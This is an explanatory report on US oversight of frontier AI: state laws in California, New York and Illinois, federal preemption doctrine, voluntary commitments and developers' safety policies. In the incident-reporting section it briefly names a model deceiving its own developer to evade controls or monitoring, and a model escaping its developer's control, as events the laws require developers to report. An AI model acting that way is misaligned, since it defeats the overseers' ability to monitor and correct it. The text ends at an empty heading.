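# Federal, State and Voluntary Oversight of Frontier AI in the United States, and the Positions of Industry Groups

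## Who can regulate frontier AI in the United States

Frontier AI regulation in the United States concerns the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The dispute is over whether the states, the federal government, or both should set binding safety rules for those companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the subject, but Congress has not. The federal government deals with developers mainly through agreements, and some members of Congress want to create federal duties and override parts of the state laws at the same time. On December 1, 2026, a Republican legislator from Utah, the head of a technology industry association and the director of a privacy group debated the issue on a panel. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed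 about how much authority the federal government should have and whether a national law should displace state requirements.

### What the laws cover

The statutes and bills share most of their vocabulary. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many products) trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A hundred thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days of continuous running to reach that threshold, which helps explain why the rules reach so few firms. Because the threshold measures computation rather than danger, a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do, but it will miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

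The main statutes and bills define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to mass death or injury, or to at least $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state definitions require the harm to come from a "single incident" but the draft does not. Thousands of separate frauds that together cost $1 billion might therefore count under the draft, but would not under the state laws.

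The central duty of large developers is to write and publish a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", covering subjects the law prescribes. The framework must state at what point the developer considers a risk catastrophic and what it does to limit that risk. It must also explain how the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, a copy of which is enough to run it), who inside the company makes decisions, and how the company handles models it uses internally but has not released. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model.

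### Three approaches

Of the three approaches, only state law now binds anyone by statute. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies that train frontier models, with heavier duties for large developers, which the laws define partly by revenue. Companies that break these laws face financial penalties, which Future of Privacy Forum puts at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois. Because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, a duty in one large state can affect what the company does everywhere.

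Voluntary arrangements between developers and the federal government commit only the companies that agree to them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under such agreements. A White House executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary framework under which certain developers share models with the government before public release, so that it can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. A company that withdraws or breaks its commitments faces no statutory fine for doing so, but it risks its standing with the government and the public. How much that matters depends on the company and the administration in office.

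Under the remaining approach, Congress would make the rule. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bind frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop. Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that judges whether their safeguards are adequate. As a kind of trade-off, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The same two members wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is now at the center of the House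 debate.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two kinds of preemption by how Congress shows its intent. In express preemption, the statute specifies which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, the statute has no such provision, or an incomplete one, and a court infers from the statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law.

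Implied preemption comes in two kinds. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states may not legislate on it at all, even consistently with federal rules. Nuclear safety is such a field, but it does not cover every state law about nuclear plants. The Supreme Court upheld a California law that blocked new plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic. Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The Court illustrated impossibility with a hypothetical federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. No seller could satisfy both, so the state law would be preempted.

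When Congress writes an express preemption clause, it can set a ceiling or a floor. Under ceiling preemption, states may not require more than the federal rule does on the same matter. Under floor preemption, stricter state laws remain in force, and the federal rule overrides weaker ones. A moratorium instead bans states from enacting or enforcing AI laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place.

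Whether Congress pairs preemption with federal rules matters legally as well as politically. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out that when Congress has preempted state laws, it has typically replaced them with a substantive federal rule. They also note that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it. On that reading, a moratorium on state AI laws that imposes no duties on developers is vulnerable to constitutional challenge, and attaching real federal duties would make it much safer.

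A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause does not touch. It can protect so many laws that a broad preemption clause displaces little, or it can protect less than its supporters expected. A Duke University guide (2022) cautions that the effect depends greatly on the specific words. The 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws, for instance, spared laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal impediments to AI. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that courts might read any ambiguity in that proposal narrowly, because of a traditional presumption that Congress does not mean to displace state law. That suggestion is weak because, as the Congressional Research Service records, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the presumption no longer applies to express preemption clauses.

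### A worked example: 24 hours or 72

Suppose a state requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law requiring a report to a federal agency within 72 hours. Whether the state deadline still applies depends on what else Congress wrote into the law.

| Federal law | The state's 24-hour rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
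| 72 hours, no preemption clause | Survives, unless a court finds that it obstructs Congress's purpose | Report to the state within 24 hours and to the federal agency within 72 |
| 72 hours as a floor | Survives | The same |
| 72 hours as a ceiling | Falls | Report to the federal agency within 72 hours |
| 72 hours, plus a moratorium on state AI laws | Has no force until the moratorium ends | Report to the federal agency within 72 hours for now |
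| A moratorium and no federal deadline | Has no force until the moratorium ends | Nothing, for now |

Under ordinary conflict preemption, shown in the top row, the state law would usually survive, though people often expect otherwise. A developer that reports to both offices after 20 hours has obeyed both laws, so it is in a better position than the avocado seller. Compliance with both would be impossible if, for example, Congress forbade any disclosure in the first 72 hours so that investigators could work undisturbed. The obstacle test is less predictable. If Congress had chosen 72 hours because it wanted companies to establish the facts before they reported, a court could hold that the state's shorter deadline frustrates that purpose. Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a speaker on the December panel, favors using ordinary conflict preemption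 to settle direct conflicts between federal and state law, provided the federal law is strong enough.

Under a federal ceiling, a state law can be preempted even if developers could comply with both it and the federal law. Ceiling clauses often forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court applied such a clause to California's slaughterhouse rules and found them preempted, although slaughterhouses could have followed both sets of rules. A state that copied the federal deadline exactly would probably keep its law, since the Court has read some such clauses to spare state duties that are "genuinely equivalent" to federal ones. The state could even let injured people sue for damages over a breach when federal law does not. Field preemption goes further and would displace even an identical state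 law.

A federal floor has precedents in consumer law. Several federal statutes displace only "inconsistent" state laws and provide that a state law is not inconsistent if it protects consumers better. If the federal floor were a 72-hour deadline, a state could require 24 hours, but a developer in a state that allows 96 would still have to meet the federal deadline.

If the ceiling had a savings clause protecting state laws on emergency notification, the 24-hour rule might survive, provided a court agreed that it was such a law. Whether people can still sue also depends on the wording. The Supreme Court generally reads a ban on state "requirements" to include duties that judges have developed through lawsuits, such as the duty of reasonable care, but it read the phrase "a law or regulation" in a boating statute to cover only what legislatures and agencies enact. Even a savings clause may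 not protect a lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court relied partly on one to hold that a car-safety statute did not expressly bar injury suits, but still found the suit before it impliedly preempted.

New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the June draft would do the same. If Congress enacted the draft's deadlines as a ceiling on state requirements, they would override the stricter 72-hour deadline for most incidents, but enacting them as a floor would change nothing in New York or Illinois.

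### Who speaks for industry

Companies take part in this dispute through several kinds of organization with different interests. One kind is the industry association, which speaks for its member companies. Examples are the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose chief executive, Matt Schruers, sat on the December panel, and BSA, which represents business-software companies. BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) is typical of the papers that such associations address to Congress. An association has to take positions that all its members can accept, and many of those members will never train a frontier model.

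Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic speak for themselves and are the ones frontier laws bind. Investors such as venture capital firms hold stakes in many AI companies, including start-ups far below the 10^26 threshold. The best-known type of election spending group is the super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its donors can be developers, investors or individuals, so voters can learn little from its name about who funds it.

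### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven AI developers give the White House voluntary safety commitments.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate strikes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls a clear rejection.
- September 29, 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- November 17, 2025: Reports emerge that House Republican leaders may add preemption to the annual defense bill, as Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, recounts.
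- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes as targeting state rules and using federal funding as pressure.
- January 9, 2026: The Justice Department forms a task force to challenge state AI laws in court; according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), no other agency met the order's March deadline.
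- March 20, 2026: The White House issues a legislative framework for Congress that, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes, creates no immediate duties.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their draft, whose three-year bar eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) locates in Section 121.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.
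- December 1, 2026: Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to preempt only less stringent state laws, which would make it a floor.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, and Republicans at least 173. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes the result as the Democrats' largest election majority since 1990. Three seats remain undecided in early December. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) lists a recount in Minnesota, with certification due December 8, and two runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. In the Senate, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 seats, up from 47.

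From January 3, 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote and which investigations begin. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans, and the president can veto them, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) points out. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House, on the present count, and 11 in the Senate. Bills that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. So after January, Republicans will no longer be able to pass a moratorium without Democrats, who will themselves need Republican votes to pass a floor. Of the December panelists, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, was not confident of a comprehensive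 one. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

State governments have fewer such obstacles. Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships for the first time since 1993 (Bickerton, *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins Makes History With Alaska Victory*, 2026). They also gained control of both the legislature and the governor's office in Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin (Los Angeles Times, *Democrats flip Georgia state House*, 2026). Democrats will likely have full control of 22 states and Republicans of 17, with 10 divided and Nebraska not counted (KCLU, *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures*, 2026).

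The new majorities may not spend their time on frontier models. A political scientist in The Straits Times' *Blue wave crashes through US state government races* expected them to start with the cost of living, including the minimum wage, Medicaid and labor rights. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but that result combines the safety of models with the local effects of data centers. Party also doesn't reliably predict a legislator's view. Fiefia, a Republican, plans to bring back a Utah bill that would require safety protocols and incident reports. The more immediate change may be in the courts, because Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and state attorneys general defend their states' laws when the Justice Department sues.

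## What state frontier AI laws require

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work needed to comply with the others. As of early December 2026, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

### How the three laws are related

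The text that the state laws share comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and convened a working group to propose a different policy. SB 53 follows the group's June 2025 report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

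New York's legislature had passed its own bill in the same month as the California report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the main article of the first version with one modeled on SB 53, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls a substantial overhaul. The amending bill, on the website of the New York State Senate (2026), opens with a finding that New York "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation", copying what SB 53's preamble says about California. The final version also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After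 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, borrows California's whistleblower provisions and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, registration rule and higher fines for repeat violations. It also requires an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Unlike New York's law, it requires a system for internal whistleblower reporting and bars local AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts both among the law's distinctive features, although California's SB 53 contains a nearly identical reporting system and also overrides local rules on catastrophic risk.

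| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
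| Incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with a right to sue | None in the act | Yes, with no right to sue under the act |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
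| Who sues for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Which companies the laws cover

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and later work on the same model counts toward the total. For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs) reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and falls under the law, although neither stage passes the threshold alone.

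A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The $500 million threshold is the same in all three states. Because the test is based on revenue, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little is not a large developer, regardless of which models it trains. It must still publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a safety framework.

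Whether the laws apply depends little on where the developer is located. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, which in practice means every major developer in the world. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state and exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

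Crowell & Moring estimate that only a handful of models were above the threshold in mid-2026, but cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, a fixed threshold will gradually cover models well behind the frontier. To address this, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

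### Safety frameworks

A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. The three laws list the same ten subjects for the framework to cover, including how the developer uses national and international standards, when it brings in outside assessors, how it reviews its safeguards before a release, and how it responds to incidents.

The developer decides what to write under each heading. None of the laws specifies how dangerous a model must be before the company has to act, or how well the company must protect its model weights. A developer could cover outside assessors in one sentence by stating that it consults them when it sees a need. New York's wording is a little stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York's attorney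 general would therefore have a stronger case against a vague document.

In all three states, a company that breaks its published framework commits a violation separate from any other breach. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is the strongest feature of the laws. It also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises general. A developer that promises a particular test before every release can be fined for skipping one, a risk it mostly avoids by promising only "appropriate" testing.

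Companies may also weaken their frameworks. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The change needs no official approval, and the public may learn of it only after it has taken effect. A company that expects to miss one of its own commitments can therefore remove the commitment first, as long as it publishes a justification.

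### Transparency reports and internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report contains mostly basic product information: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card (the technical document many developers already publish with a new model) satisfies this requirement if it contains this information. Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

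Developers must publish a report on a model only when they deploy it, which the laws define as making it available to third parties. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it. To cover that gap, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it. Because the requirement covers "any assessment" a developer makes, a developer that makes none has nothing to summarize, although its framework must describe how it assesses this risk.

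### Critical safety incidents

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and the definition is narrower than the term suggests. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or removal of model weights, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, with more than 50 people as the threshold for mass death or serious injury;
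- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold, and the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. The definition therefore works poorly for early warning, although the California and New York legislatures both listed timely warning to public authorities among their reasons for requiring reports.

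The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's runs from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

Each law also allows a federal rule to replace the state's reporting rule. In California and New York, the state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts for the federal standard can then meet its state reporting duty by complying with that standard, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois offers a wider exemption that covers its whole act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, but only if the federal rule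 also requires comparable independent audits. Since guidance documents qualify, a voluntary federal standard could in principle become binding on companies that choose this route, because failing to meet it would then violate state law.

### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

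This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who come across a problem, such as engineers or salespeople, have to rely on the general whistleblower statutes, which both laws leave in place.

California and Illinois differ on remedies for whistleblowers. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an employee can sue, obtain an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Illinois copied the duties but not these provisions, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* states that it creates no private right to sue. New York's act has no whistleblower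 section.

### Illinois's annual audit

From January 1, 2028, every large developer under the Illinois act must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

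The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring review on its own premises and limiting notes and copies. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

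The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor has no duty to check whether the company concealed an incident. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough, and can truthfully report substantial compliance if a company promises very little and does it.

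Even so, the audit fills a gap. In California and New York, nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it follows its framework, and officials may learn of a breach only from an employee, from a journalist or from its consequences. An auditor with access to internal records could find that a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The audit's value will depend heavily on who conducts it. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

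### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California has started to build such a list without requiring anyone to use it. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on the outside assessment of AI systems.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028 how auditors apply to be designated as independent verification organizations, what criteria they must meet and when the state can suspend or end the designation. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An organization may charge market rates for an assessment, but payment may not depend on the findings. Each designated organization will report annually to the agency and the legislature on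 its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California. A developer might still want an audit, because having had one under a recognized standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, although it does not decide the case.

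SB 813 does not require any AI model to be assessed. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for assessing AI safety risks, which fairly describes what the law prepares for.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. An earlier version would have had the Government Operations Agency enroll auditors and take public complaints about their misconduct. The agency estimated in August 2025 that this version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but later amendments may have changed the cost.

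A developer that needs an auditor under the Illinois law could choose one that California has designated, as evidence that the auditor is competent. But California's criteria are due on the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins, so large developers may have to choose auditors for the first round of audits before California has designated any.

### Fines and who can impose them

In all three states, the attorney general has to go to court to recover a fine, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

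Unlike the June federal draft, none of the state laws' penalty sections counts each day of a continuing breach as a new violation. New York and Illinois do, however, charge large developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. Large developers must also pay a share of what it costs the state to run the law. Both laws forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, as a licensing rule would, but neither gives the agency grounds to refuse a complete filing.

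The acts do not change other law, so people harmed by a frontier model can still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability rules where those apply.

### A worked example: stolen model weights

Suppose a developer had revenue of $2 billion last year. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, it discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its newest model. All three laws will be in force by then.

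A developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft to any of the three states if nobody has been hurt yet, and it cannot be fined for not reporting. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers does not apply either, at least as worded, because it also requires a critical safety incident. A member of the company's safety staff could still warn California's attorney general, and would be legally protected if they reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

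Two weeks later, at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 15, the developer learns that the thieves used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient suffered an injury as a result. The theft now qualifies, and the deadlines start to run:

- **New York:** a report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 18.
- **Illinois:** a report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the attorney general, also by 9 a.m. on March 18.
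- **California:** a report to the Office of Emergency Services by March 30.

If the thieves are threatening other hospitals, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on March 16. The reports to the states can be short. They include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description. The states' forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain how the intruders got in.

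A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that reports to none of the three states and has no earlier violations faces fines of up to $1 million in each. The $3 million total is 0.15% of its annual revenue. If it has an earlier violation in both New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $7 million ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million), or 0.35%. For a company of this size, damage to its reputation and the risk of injury suits would probably matter more than the fines.

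The theft may also reveal a second violation if the developer never put in place security measures it promised in its framework. California could then seek another $1 million, and New York could seek up to $3 million if a court treated this as a subsequent violation. It is less clear whether Illinois could fine the developer in 2027, because the state's act sets no separate start date for the fine for breaking one's own framework, while the duty to have a framework begins only in 2028.

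A developer with revenue of $400 million would have the same reporting deadlines and face no fine under any of these provisions.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

For now, evidence on compliance can come only from California, because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. Even in California, it is hard to say what the law has changed. When the legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A published framework is therefore weak evidence that the law has had an effect. Better evidence would be a framework that became more specific after January 2026, or a company that changed a release to comply with its framework.

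Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents through a portal run by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The portal's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of reports and mentions no enforcement action. Enforcement may still have occurred, because the page exists to collect reports and the attorney general brings any suit for penalties. A suit would normally appear in public court records, but an inquiry that ended without one might leave no public trace.

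Starting on January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregate information on the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A low count in California would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models caused little harm, that companies failed to report incidents, or that serious events fell outside the law's narrow definition of an incident.

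All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. None of the laws creates a procedure for officials to review a redaction before publication.

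In Illinois, even the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report from the developer. If the emergency agency or the attorney general requests access, the act again provides for a redacted version, so officials may see less than the auditor did. However, the act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

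The states have also given their agencies different powers and funding. New York's office can write regulations and may consider further requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. Both it and Illinois's agency can charge their costs to large developers. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such fee and no general power to make rules under SB 53. It must review the incident reports that developers file, but no California agency is required to read the frameworks and check whether companies follow them.

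## Voluntary commitments, federal testing and the White House accord

The federal government also relies on developers' own safety promises, but unlike California, New York and Illinois, it does not back them with fines. It began with companies' public pledges in 2023, then added agreements that let federal staff test new models, and later the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026.

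### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study social risks such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as disease. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined, bringing the total to 16.

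The pledges covered only models more powerful than those already on the market in mid-2023. They set no deadlines, and some gave no standard of success. For example, a company could meet a pledge to "invest" in security with almost any amount of spending.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that told developers to report their largest training runs and their safety test results to the government. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, says the administration already knew that pledges alone would not be enough (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the reporting duty but left the pledges unchanged.

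### How companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments, counting only public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged about 54%.

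A company with a zero in this study may still have protected its weights well and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. But the public cannot tell such a company from one that ignored its promise, which is a problem for any system that relies on reputation to punish broken promises.

The *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, measures safety practices more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The grades depend on the experts' views of good practice, so they are weaker evidence of whether companies kept their commitments.

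### Anthropic's change of policy

Developers' own safety frameworks are more specific than the 2023 pledges because they tie safeguards to what a model can do. For example, if tests suggest a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the framework may call for stronger protection of the model's weights and stricter limits on its answers. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

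Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and on Risk Reports.

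A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, the pause may do little for safety and leave less careful companies in the lead. But companies are most tempted to skip safeguards when the race is close, which is when Anthropic would no longer have to pause under the new condition. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

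Anthropic did not need a regulator's consent to make this change, and SB 53, which also lets developers weaken their frameworks, would not have prevented it. A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53, as Anthropic does. The part of the law that lets California enforce promises in the framework does not cover promises made only in the voluntary policy.

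### CAISI's testing agreements

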